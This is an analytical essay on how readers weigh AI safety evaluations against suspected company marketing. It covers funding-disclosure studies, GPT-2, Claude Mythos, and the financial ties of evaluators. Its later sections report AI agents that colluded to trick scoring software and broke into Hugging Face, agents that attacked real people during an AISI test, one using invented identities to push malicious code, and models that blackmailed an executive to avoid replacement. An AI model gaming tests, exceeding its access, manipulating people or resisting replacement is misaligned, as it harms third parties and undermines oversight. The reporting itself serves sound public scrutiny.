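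METR spoke against its own interest in 2024 when it said it had never audited GPT-4. The statement lowered METR's standing, and that alone gives readers reason to believe it. But readers of an AI evaluation can often examine the method as well, whereas students judging a fictional classmate had only his words and background to go on. A source that knows people trust statements against interest could also make a small concession to win trust for a larger claim.

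### Telling readers who paid

Medicine has better experiments on conflicts of interest, because researchers can show doctors the same trial with different sponsors. Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) invented three drugs and wrote 27 short summaries of trials. Each drug had one trial of high rigour, one of medium and one of low, and every trial had three versions. One version named no funder, one named the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and one named a drug company in which the lead author had a financial interest. Each doctor read three summaries. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* describes the experiment at length.

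The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones and were more willing to prescribe a drug after a rigorous trial. But they marked down company-funded trials at every level of rigour. When a trial named a company as its funder instead of naming no funder, the odds that they would rate it highly rigorous fell by 37%, that they would have confidence in the results by 29%, and that they would prescribe the drug by 32%. They were about half as willing to prescribe after a company trial as after an NIH trial.

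Kesselheim and colleagues worried that the doctors were too suspicious, since a large, blinded, randomised trial gives a sponsor fewer chances to distort the outcome. In the calculation, rigour should lower q, and doctors who discount a rigorous trial as heavily as a sloppy one are ignoring that. The surgeon David Gorski replied in Science-Based Medicine that even the best-designed trial can mislead if the sponsor reports its results selectively. He concluded that the doctors' level of scepticism was about right, or perhaps slightly too high.

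Two European experiments found no such discount. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which 354 French general practitioners each read one of 75 real summaries of company-funded drug trials, all with favourable conclusions. A third of the doctors saw no funding information, a third saw the funder's name, and a third saw the funder's name and the authors' financial ties. Compared with giving no funding information, naming only the funder raised confidence by 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and naming both the funder and the authors' ties lowered it by 0.4 points. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the researchers had designed the experiment to detect only a large effect, so it could have missed a moderate one.

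In *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes*, Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues (2019) surveyed 395 Dutch psychiatrists about a summary of a trial of "vinquerine", a fictional antipsychotic. Those who saw that a company had funded the trial rated its credibility at 4.64 out of 10, essentially the same as the 4.76 from those who did not see this. Yet the same psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence results. They apparently did not apply this general belief to the trial in front of them.

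The psychiatrists did discount positive results. They rated the trial's credibility at 5.10 when vinquerine worked no better than an existing drug, and at 4.29 when it worked better. Tijdink and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists knew medical journals publish too many positive results. By the arithmetic, company funding should have widened that gap, because a company has a reason to exaggerate a success and none to invent a failure, but the gap was the same whoever funded the trial.

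The results may conflict because some experiments drew more attention to money than others. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) reports that the American doctors knew the study was about funding disclosure, although the invitations Science-Based Medicine describes mentioned only prescribing decisions. The American doctors also read three summaries with different funding notes, which encouraged them to compare the three. The French and Dutch doctors each read one summary and did not know what the researchers were comparing. Macmillan's textbook adds that people are harder to persuade on a subject they care about when they expect someone to try.

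This suggests that a line about funding at the end of an AI safety report may change few readers' minds, while a widely read post that calls the report marketing could change many. That is a guess, because these doctors were not reading about AI. Doctors are also trained to judge trials and use them to decide how to treat patients, whereas most people who read about AI evaluations have no such training and no decision to make.

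People may soon forget where a claim came from. Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave people articles on four disputed topics, such as whether to sell antihistamines without a prescription, and attributed the same text to a trustworthy source for some readers and an untrustworthy one for others. The trustworthy source changed more minds at first, but a month later its advantage had faded as people forgot where they had read the claim. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect. Someone who dismisses an AI finding as publicity may half believe it a month later without having looked at the evidence.

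### False alarms

A source's record of past warnings also affects how people respond to the next one. The best evidence comes from tornado warnings, because weather services issue many of them and everyone can see afterwards whether a tornado came. By one common estimate, about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share, a typical difference between places, went with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. This pattern is consistent with residents having learned to ignore warnings.

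Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found little sign of this. The actual share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether its residents said they took shelter, and people's estimates of that share were unrelated to the real figure. The survey relied on what people said they did, while Simmons and Sutter used casualty figures. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, which is a reason to prefer the casualty figures, but places with many false alarms may also differ in ways that Simmons and Sutter could not fully account for.

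A high share of false alarms does not prove that the source is careless or dishonest. The test described earlier raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. If only one model in fifty has the dangerous ability, an honest evaluator using that test would be wrong in about six of every seven warnings, because there are so many more safe models than dangerous ones. Acting on each warning may still be sensible if the harm is large and the precaution is easy, as with going to the cellar during a tornado warning.

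AI warnings are harder to check than tornado warnings, which residents can judge by the next morning. If an evaluator reports that attackers can get past a model's safeguards and the lab fixes the flaw, the warning may look like a false alarm because the fix prevented the attack. Readers may also count a lab's own overblown predictions against an outside evaluator who never made them. And people don't suspect the weather service of issuing tornado warnings to sell a product, as they do with AI warnings.

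### Certificates and warning labels

Readers who cannot assess an evaluation themselves might rely on a certificate instead. In *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested this with 520 people, who imagined investing an inheritance through an online bank. Some had an AI adviser with no information about its quality, some had one that a reliable agency had certified as unbiased, and some had one with a mathematical proof that it would respect their investment preferences. A control group had a certified human adviser.

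The certificate and the proof barely changed how far people trusted the adviser. The median investment was 30% higher when the adviser had a proof, but the difference was not statistically firm. News of how the investment had turned out did change their trust. This is discouraging for evaluators, because a formal proof covers every possible input and is much stronger evidence than any test of a frontier model can provide. Yet Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used such systems called an adviser's certification very important.

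Other experiments have had mixed results. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which trust labels for AI raised users' trust and another, by Wischnewski and colleagues, that found no evidence that they did. Studies of seals for online shops are similarly divided. One proposed explanation is that a label adds nothing once people already trust the product enough. Some people may also not know what the label means, and so have no reason to respond to it.

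Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, most of whom worked with AI, about labels modelled on the European energy labels for household appliances. Their trust depended mainly on how usable the label was and how credible its issuer was. They disagreed on whether an outside body should issue labels or developers should certify themselves. One compared the label to shopping for a washing machine and called it "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true". The labels described accuracy and energy use, not safety, and the views of 16 volunteers can't be generalized to the public. But the interviewee's caveat applies to any seal, because a reader who doubts the evaluator will also doubt its label.

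Warning labels have done better than certificates. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 American Facebook and Twitter users eight posts each, half of them false. One group saw no warnings. For the other groups, the false posts carried warnings from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. Every kind of warning lowered trust in the false posts, and the AI tool's warnings worked slightly better than the rest. They were clearly the most effective among people who distrusted news organisations, but had no advantage among people who trusted those organisations.

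Even a messenger that many people dislike can therefore change what they believe, and the size of the effect depends partly on whom the reader distrusted beforehand. However, Horne's experiment was an easier setting than a dispute over AI safety, because the warnings were always right and appeared only on false posts, and no rival source called them a stunt.

### When danger is a selling point

A driver who reads that a car's brakes fail does not usually suspect the carmaker of planting the story, because bad brakes lead to lost sales and lawsuits. If the tester has ties to the car industry, a reader will suspect a slant toward safety. In the table, a report of danger therefore keeps its full force at 67%, and only a reassuring report loses some. Drug trials are similar, since everybody knows the sponsor wants the drug to work. All the doctors in the funding experiments were judging research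 of this kind.

The same ability can make an AI model both dangerous and worth buying. A model that can break into a corporate network could also help the company's security staff find weaknesses before attackers do. A report of that ability might attract investors and security customers, frighten other customers, and give regulators a reason to restrict the model. The lab might welcome the report when it is raising money but dread it when it is facing new legislation. Readers who cannot tell whether the lab stands to gain or lose from a report have to allow for both possibilities.

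At the numbers used here, this uncertainty weakens warnings much more than reassurances. Between the carmaker's row of the table and the row with suspicion both ways, the figure after a danger report falls from 67% to 40%, while the figure after a reassuring report rises only from 9% to 10%. An honest test rarely reports danger where there is none, so even a modest chance of deliberate exaggeration makes a false warning several times more likely. An evaluator that finds a dangerous ability therefore has a harder time convincing readers than a crash tester that finds a weak door, even if both are equally competent and honest.

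The lab's interest is clearer in some findings than in others. Findings that a model cheats or has weak safeguards do not help to sell it, so even a reader who suspects AISI of favouring the labs should discount them very little. A measurement of how well a model hacks deserves more caution, because it could also advertise the model's abilities.

What the lab wants also matters only to the extent that the evaluator wants it too or depends on the lab enough to go along. Critics often don't check whether either is true. If Anthropic gained from AISI's report on Claude Mythos Preview, that is a reason to examine AISI's ties to Anthropic, but it is not evidence that AISI would report a successful attack that hadn't happened.

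Hearing from both sides may not solve the problem. The economist Jesse Shapiro (2014) modelled a journalist who reports expert opinion to a voter while two interested parties pay for advocates with credentials. Advocates are easier to find when experts are divided, so the voter can learn something from their presence. But the competition can also leave the voter knowing less, especially when a lot of money is at stake and the experts probably agree. Shapiro had climate change in mind, and his model fits the debate over the largest AI risks less well because AI researchers disagree more about those than climate scientists do about warming. It fits narrower questions better, such as whether an AI model completed a simulated attack. Experts need not be divided on that, but an article that sets one expert's alarm against another's accusation that the finding is publicity could easily make it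 seem that they are.

Readers can partly protect themselves by deciding, before they see the result, which result they would find suspicious. If they would suspect either one, they can still learn something from the report unless the probabilities of a slant in each direction add up to 100%, which would mean that the evaluator had settled on its answer before running the test.

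## How company publicity colours outside findings

Most readers hear about an AI model from the company that made it before they hear about an outside tester's findings. They may then compare those findings with the company's claims, though comparing them with findings on earlier models would tell them more.

### GPT-2, 2019

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a user's text for a page or more, but released only a much smaller version. The company explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that people might use the full model to write fake news, impersonate others online or produce spam. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It also disclosed that it had hand-picked the printed samples, and that the model wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics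 such as Brexit.

Few of these qualifications reached the headlines. OpenAI had briefed selected journalists on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time, so many articles about an AI too dangerous to release appeared on the same day. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* collected the complaints that followed. The language researcher Matt Gardner wrote that journalists had seen the large model but no researchers he knew of had. Yann LeCun joked that every new human could also spread fake news, and asked whether people should stop making babies. According to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society*, François Chollet, who founded the Keras deep learning library, was among those who called the affair a fear-mongering publicity stunt. OpenAI later said it had not known GPT-2 to be dangerous but could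 not rule it out.

The decision also had defenders. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered how people might misuse the models they released.

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August and the full model in November. Over those nine months it gave several universities access, as Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Researchers at Cornell asked people to judge news stories that GPT-2 had written. People found stories from a mid-sized version credible about 66% of the time and stories from the two largest versions credible about 75% of the time, similar to real New York Times articles. The researchers had picked the most readable three or four of every 20 stories, though. When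 they repeated the test without hand-picking, the two largest versions differed only slightly. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained copies of GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that the copies could produce text consistent with each ideology.

These measurements partly supported OpenAI's worry, since people did find the fake news believable. But on public forums, OpenAI found people discussing misuse and no evidence that they had carried it out. It attributed the discussion to the media attention after its own announcement. Meanwhile, students at two universities had built their own copies of the model, and one group published its copy.

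Sceptics still cite GPT-2 because OpenAI warned of danger, the press amplified the warning, and no visible disaster followed the release. Some of the same people are also still involved in the field. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic.

The episode is weaker evidence of a marketing habit than it sounds. OpenAI had admitted its uncertainty, and it released the model after looking for misuse and finding little. Solaiman and colleagues also acknowledge that this monitoring could have missed skilled groups working in private, so the absence of visible harm does not prove that the worry was unfounded. OpenAI is easier to fault for publicising the danger months before it published any outside measurements, by which time most readers had made up their minds.

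### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations, which could use Mythos to find and fix flaws in their own software. It offered up to $100 million in free use, after which participants would pay.

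Anthropic said in Mythos's system card that it was not releasing the model generally because of the large increase in its abilities. But according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangers, said the company had never formally planned to release this version to everyone. Both statements can be true, but many people who heard that the model was too dangerous to release probably imagined a finished product that Anthropic had pulled at the last moment.

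Some of those who called this marketing had interests of their own. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, had already accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. After the Mythos announcement, he said Anthropic had a pattern of using fear to market new products and gave GPT-2 as an example, although that was OpenAI's model. Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, competes with Anthropic, called the approach "fear-based marketing". On the day of the Mythos launch, Axios reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model that it would release only to a small set of companies.

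Other critics raised technical objections. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies' claims, wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that Anthropic had made the task easier for the model by switching off sandboxing, which isolates a program from the rest of the computer. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, made the same objection to Anthropic's test on the Firefox browser, and added that an older Anthropic model had found the crashes that Mythos was supposed to turn into attacks. In that test, Mythos fully succeeded in 72% of attempts, but in only 4.4% once Anthropic removed two Firefox flaws that the model had nearly always relied on.

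These are fair criticisms of the Firefox result, and critics could make them because Anthropic had published the details. But flyingpenguin went on to conclude that "The security story is ALL marketing and basically no evidence", which is far more than the weakness of one test can support. NewsX's *Mythos drama* reports LeCun's verdict as "BS from self-delusion", which accuses Anthropic of fooling itself rather than of trying to frighten customers, as Altman had alleged.

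### Two readings of one report

AISI published its own results the same month. Mythos completed the simulated corporate takeover in three of ten attempts. AISI also gave it short puzzles that involve breaking into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, and no model could solve any of those before April 2025. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once someone gave it access.

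Some readers treated independent evaluations as confirmation of Anthropic's warning. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the think tank IAPS, cited them alongside Anthropic's own evaluations as evidence of significant advances, and urged policymakers to treat AI's hacking abilities as an urgent national security risk.

Quinn, in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, took AISI's report as a reason for doubt. He reported its numbers accurately, but wrote that the model's performance "fell short of the AI‑doomsday scenario Anthropic initially implied" and suggested that its failure on the industrial simulation might be a useful "reality check". Three successes in ten are remarkable, because no earlier model had ever finished the attack. The result looks modest only when compared with Anthropic's publicity, which AISI had not written and was not trying to defend.

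Publicity can also lead reporters to read a conclusion into a report that does not contain one. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* reported that AISI had found Mythos unable to attack hardened networks reliably. AISI had not tested Mythos on hardened networks and had left the question open. The lack of an answer may disappoint readers who want to know whether Anthropic exaggerated, but it does not show that the model failed.

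### Later evidence on Mythos

In May AISI disclosed that it had tested an early version of Mythos in April. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. These results made Quinn's reality check out of date after about a month. In the same tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the corporate attack in three of ten attempts, matching the April result for Mythos.

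That match helps explain why well-informed people disagreed. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos on many hacking tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found that some of these comparisons used the early version of Mythos, which was close to GPT-5.5, and that others used tests on which both models were near the maximum score.

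The ceiling also weakens an argument by the computer scientist Cal Newport. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he noted that Mythos scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a well-known security test, against 66.6% for Anthropic's previous model, and judged this solid incremental progress. But Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated, because some of its problems are too badly described for any model to solve as intended. A gap of 16.5 points near the ceiling can hide a larger difference in ability.

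Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. It estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend in this skill (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

The evidence on finding new flaws was much less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had just given away up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them. The startup AISLE reported that some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a flaw in code that someone has picked out is easier than finding it among millions of lines.

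The hardest test of Anthropic's Mythos model was on curl, a widely used program for transferring data, whose maintainers had already searched its code with several AI tools. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This was only one program, but the maintainers knew the code and had no reason to advertise the model.

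Schneier claimed in April that many smaller models were just as capable as Mythos. He was wrong about building attacks but may have been partly right about finding flaws. Marcus was right that the demonstrations were easier than real life, but his judgement that Mythos was only incrementally better has held up less well. Anthropic had claimed a leap in both skills, but the outside evidence clearly supports a leap only in building attacks.

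### The incidents of July and August 2026

The Hugging Face break-in began as a test of the same sort of skill. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a collection of problems in which an AI system must turn a known software flaw into an attack. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were impossible to complete in the intended way, and the agents given those tasks were usually the ones that started looking for ways to cheat.

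Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack grew out of the agents' joint effort to trick the scoring software. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how that software worked, and less to steal answers. The researchers counted about 700 participating agents. Of the 533 using the unsanctioned message board during the attack, more than 90% soon joined in. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended for release, so these figures do not show how often a released product would behave this way.

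The investigators took no payment, but they worked within limits set by OpenAI. It chose the period they would cover, June 26 to July 13, and its own safeguards and response were out of scope. It could also remove non-public information from the published account. The investigators had two days on site and later returned twice, after finding that their data were incomplete. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. They reported that it had made mistakes in its analysis and that they could not rule out that it had deceived them.

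The break-in was an odd advertisement for OpenAI, because it showed that the agents were capable but also that the company had failed to keep them isolated. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused training for two weeks and added security controls. Such a pause is a considerable setback for a frontier lab. A company might still try to turn its response to its advantage, but that would be a poor reason to stage a break-in.

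On August 4, AISI disclosed an incident of its own in its *Incident Report* (2026). It had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the volunteer who had to approve it. The volunteer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

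The report shows some signs of publicity. AISI wrote that this was precisely the behaviour it exists to uncover, which supports the case for funding it. But most of the explanation is embarrassing for the institute, and an organisation that only wanted to look important could have left most of it out. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters meant to block hacking. In some runs it had set up the task wrongly, so the agent concluded there was no permitted solution. It also admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of open internet access quickly enough as models improved.

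Many readers saw the finding alongside company statements. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* covered AISI's report together with an announcement OpenAI made the same day. In tests by Irregular, a security company that works with OpenAI, models had mistakenly received internet access and broken into a real website because it shared a name with a fictional company in the exercise. OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that independent testing was essential. Anthropic said AISI's incident showed the need for a broader conversation about testing agents safely. Both remarks were reasonable, but they let the companies appear responsible in a story about what their models had done.

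### Did the incidents change sceptics' minds?

There is little public evidence that people have changed their minds. In April, Schneier called the alarm about Mythos mostly marketing hype. He later relayed AISI's August findings in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), describing the conduct as "genie behavior", a term he already used. His tone was different, but his opinion may not have changed. In April he doubted that Mythos was more capable than smaller models, while the August report was about agents doing things nobody had authorised, and a person can believe both that a company oversold its model and that the model is hard to control.

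Sacks had not softened his criticism two weeks after AISI's report. Kahn reported that he was accusing Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers, while Amodei was defending on X how Anthropic talks about risk. Sacks's complaint is about regulation, and someone can accept every detail of the July and August incidents and still oppose a licensing office.

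Some of the discussion moved from the models to the testers. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, introduced the August report with "It happened again" and stressed that this time a government institute had accidentally attacked others during a test. AISI had asked the agents to attack a simulated network. Their attacks on real people went beyond that task, although the instructions had not specifically ruled them out. Semafor called the conduct alarming, but it was only half right to say that, since this was a test of offensive hacking, the agents had followed their instructions.

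This is a better argument than calling everything marketing, because it addresses what happened, and AISI accepted much of it. It also limits what the incident can prove. The agents' written reasoning did not make clear whether they understood that the people were real, and AISI would not estimate how often such conduct might occur elsewhere.

About a quarter of Americans called AI leaders' warnings marketing in a Politico poll that came two months after the Hugging Face attack, but a single poll cannot show whether that share had fallen. The incidents may have persuaded many people who never wrote about them, but the critics who did write mostly saw the new facts as fitting their existing views.

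### What makes a finding look like publicity

Readers have good reason to be careful with outside praise or alarm that appears on launch day, because the company probably chose it. Anthropic's Glasswing announcement included comments from partners that had been using Mythos for several weeks. The comments may have been accurate, but the partners were receiving free use of the model, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell whether it had left out a less impressed partner. Anthropic probably would not have quoted the curl maintainer's verdict there. AISI published its April report after the launch and on its own website, so the report doesn't raise the same concern about selection.

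Findings inside a company's own report have a similar weakness. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers co-wrote OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2, and OpenAI had negotiated legal agreements with the organisations that received the model. Readers could not know what OpenAI would have done with a result it disliked. The report did include one inconvenient result. The difference between the two largest versions was small, which undercut the reason for holding back only the largest.

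Vivid stories also raise doubts about how a lab selects its results. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, models playing an assistant in a fictional company blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced. A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers", a remark that Willison quoted in March 2026. Choosing a memorable example is legitimate, but someone who learns that a lab chose it for its effect will wonder how many duller results it left out. Similarly, the 27-year-old flaw that Mythos found in the OpenBSD operating system does not show how often the model succeeds. Anthropic's figure of "thousands" of flaws was an estimate from fewer than 200 reports that people had checked, according to a Tom's Hardware analysis that Quinn cites. Such an estimate can be sound if the checked reports are typical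 of the rest, so readers need to know how Anthropic picked them.

A rate makes an anecdote easier to judge, but it can mislead when the runs behind it aren't independent. AISI's August report implies that Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth. Most of the actions belonged to a single line of activity, and later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence of how often the model misbehaves than nine independent cases would be.

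Exclusive access makes these disputes harder to settle. Newport could not try Mythos and had to argue from Anthropic's scores. The students' copies of GPT-2 gave outsiders a model to examine within months, but very few people could afford to copy a frontier model in 2026. When only one or two evaluators have seen a model, readers may have no second result from someone with different ties. They may then discount a good measurement because of a restriction the evaluator did not choose.

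The accusers' interests matter too. Altman had a competing product, so he had a reason to call Anthropic's launch marketing whether or not the claims about Mythos were true, and his remark alone is weak evidence about the model. Sacks had a political reason to make the same charge, but he conceded while making it that the concern about hacking was more legitimate than Anthropic's earlier warnings. That concession is better evidence about Mythos than his accusation, because it did not help his case against the company.

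## The evaluators' ties of money, staff and belief

The people who test AI models have interests too, which two critics set out in late 2026. In September Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give evaluators such as METR nearly the same access as an employee, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR was too close to Anthropic, too small for the job and unable to enforce anything. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued that many of the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluators, depend on money and staff from the circle of companies they want to oversee.

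Most of the facts about these ties are public, often because the evaluators disclosed them. People disagree about how much each tie should lower a reader's confidence in a finding.

### Fees, donations and free tokens

METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It refuses money from AI companies, so a lab that dislikes one of its findings cannot respond by withholding a fee. METR also tells donors that it cannot accept money from employees of frontier labs or given at their direction. METR (2026) worked under an unpaid agreement when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model's release.

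Gyges objects to METR accepting free tokens from the labs, because tokens are the main thing the labs sell and accepting millions of dollars' worth is not so different from accepting cash. The objection is that METR would be poorer without the tokens, not that it might be reselling them.

Free tokens for testing a lab's own model are hard to object to, because an evaluator has to run the model and would probably run smaller tests if it had to pay. But METR also uses free tokens for its own research and engineering, which saves it money it would otherwise have to raise. METR could answer much of Gyges's objection by publishing the value of the tokens and the share used for tests.

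Apollo Research has the opposite policy on payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that evaluators deserve fair compensation and that Apollo generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate. Apollo refuses fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from any company it tests or expects to test. It also takes people off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company.

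These rules stop a lab from buying a particular result, but an evaluator that depends on fees also wants the next contract, and a lab can hire someone else next time without giving a reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) makes the related complaint that companies select the vendors who assess them. METR has a milder version of this problem, because it has no fee to lose but would lose access and tokens if a lab dropped it.

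Transluce, a nonprofit that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, may take funding from AI developers and their employees, including payment for evaluations. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* requires it to disclose the share and give no funder editorial control. It had done no paid evaluations by November 2026, but 32% of its 2025 revenue came from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations that METR's rules would have barred.

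An organisation that gets a third of its income from one company's staff has a reason to avoid upsetting them, even though Anthropic employees who give to Transluce may do so because they worry about what Anthropic is building. Transluce deserves credit for being one of the few organisations to publish a percentage. The figure covers only people who worked for a developer when they gave, so it would leave out an outside investor, or an employee who had resigned a month earlier.

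| Evaluator | What it takes | What its rules prevent | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations; free tokens from labs | Labs withholding a fee; donations from lab employees | Reliance on tokens and access; donors who own shares in labs |
| Apollo Research | Fees at market rates | Fees that depend on the result; side grants and investments from labs | The wish for repeat business |
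| Transluce | Donations, including from lab employees; may take fees | Editorial control by funders; a hidden share of lab money | Reliance on the goodwill of lab employees |

A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have the labs pay into a common fund for assessments, so that no evaluator depended on one company's fee. The author suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, provide the initial funding. Evaluators might then worry about offending the whole industry instead of a single lab, unless someone other than the labs decided who got paid.

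Disclosure also has to be timely. Epoch AI, the research group that compared Mythos with GPT-5.5, published FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, in November 2024 without saying that OpenAI had paid for it. Epoch acknowledged the funding on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved less than 2%. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and had promised only verbally not to train on them. Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, said the contract had prevented earlier disclosure and that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known who was paying.

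In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released and got about 10%. OpenAI may have got its higher figure by using a different version, more computing power and a different selection of problems, so the gap doesn't show that it cheated. An evaluator trying to please OpenAI would probably not have published the lower figure. But by then many readers distrusted Epoch, because someone who discovers one hidden payment has to wonder whether there are others. Such a reader may also reasonably re-examine work that OpenAI had nothing to do with.

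### Where the donations come from

METR's refusal of company money would mean less if its donors got rich from those companies. Gyges argues that this is partly the case, through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work. Some steps in the argument are stronger than others.

Gyges says that Coefficient's main funders are investors in Anthropic. This is true of Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder. Anthropic named him as an investor when it announced a $124 million funding round in 2021. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of these billionaires have since moved their shares into charitable vehicles. They would then no longer profit personally, but the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic did well.

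Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. He no longer decides who gets Coefficient's grants, but the funder has long admitted to a broader problem. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, wrote in a public summary of its conflict policy that many of its staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefit from its grants.

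Open Philanthropy also gave about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit that METR split from at the end of 2023. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut this tie.

The weakest link is the $10 million that METR received from a Coefficient-funded programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood where the money would end up, but admits having no proof and adds that METR may have been the only plausible recipient, in which case RAND would probably have chosen it without any such understanding. METR's published list of supporters names neither RAND nor Coefficient, but it ends with "many others", which could include them.

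METR thanks Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and Schmidt took part in it. Organisations backed by early Anthropic investors have therefore supported METR, whatever happened at RAND. These records don't show whether either man still owns shares. METR also lists its donors without amounts, so the list doesn't show how much of its budget came from them.

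A donor's shares in a lab matter less than a fee from the lab would. METR has many donors, including the Packard Foundation and The Pew Charitable Trusts, so it could probably survive the loss of one. It's also unclear what a donor with Anthropic shares would want METR to find, since either a clean report or a frightening one might help the company. Someone who claims that such a donor biased METR should be able to say which result the donor would have preferred, and show that METR knew.

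METR also lists AISI among the organizations that have helped to fund it. Readers should allow for this when they treat a result from AISI as independent confirmation of one from METR.

### Colleagues, spouses and a shared office

METR has said some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works in Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges, who quotes this disclosure and praises METR's candour, thinks it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would have to withdraw, and Gyges believes METR as an organisation would probably fail that test.

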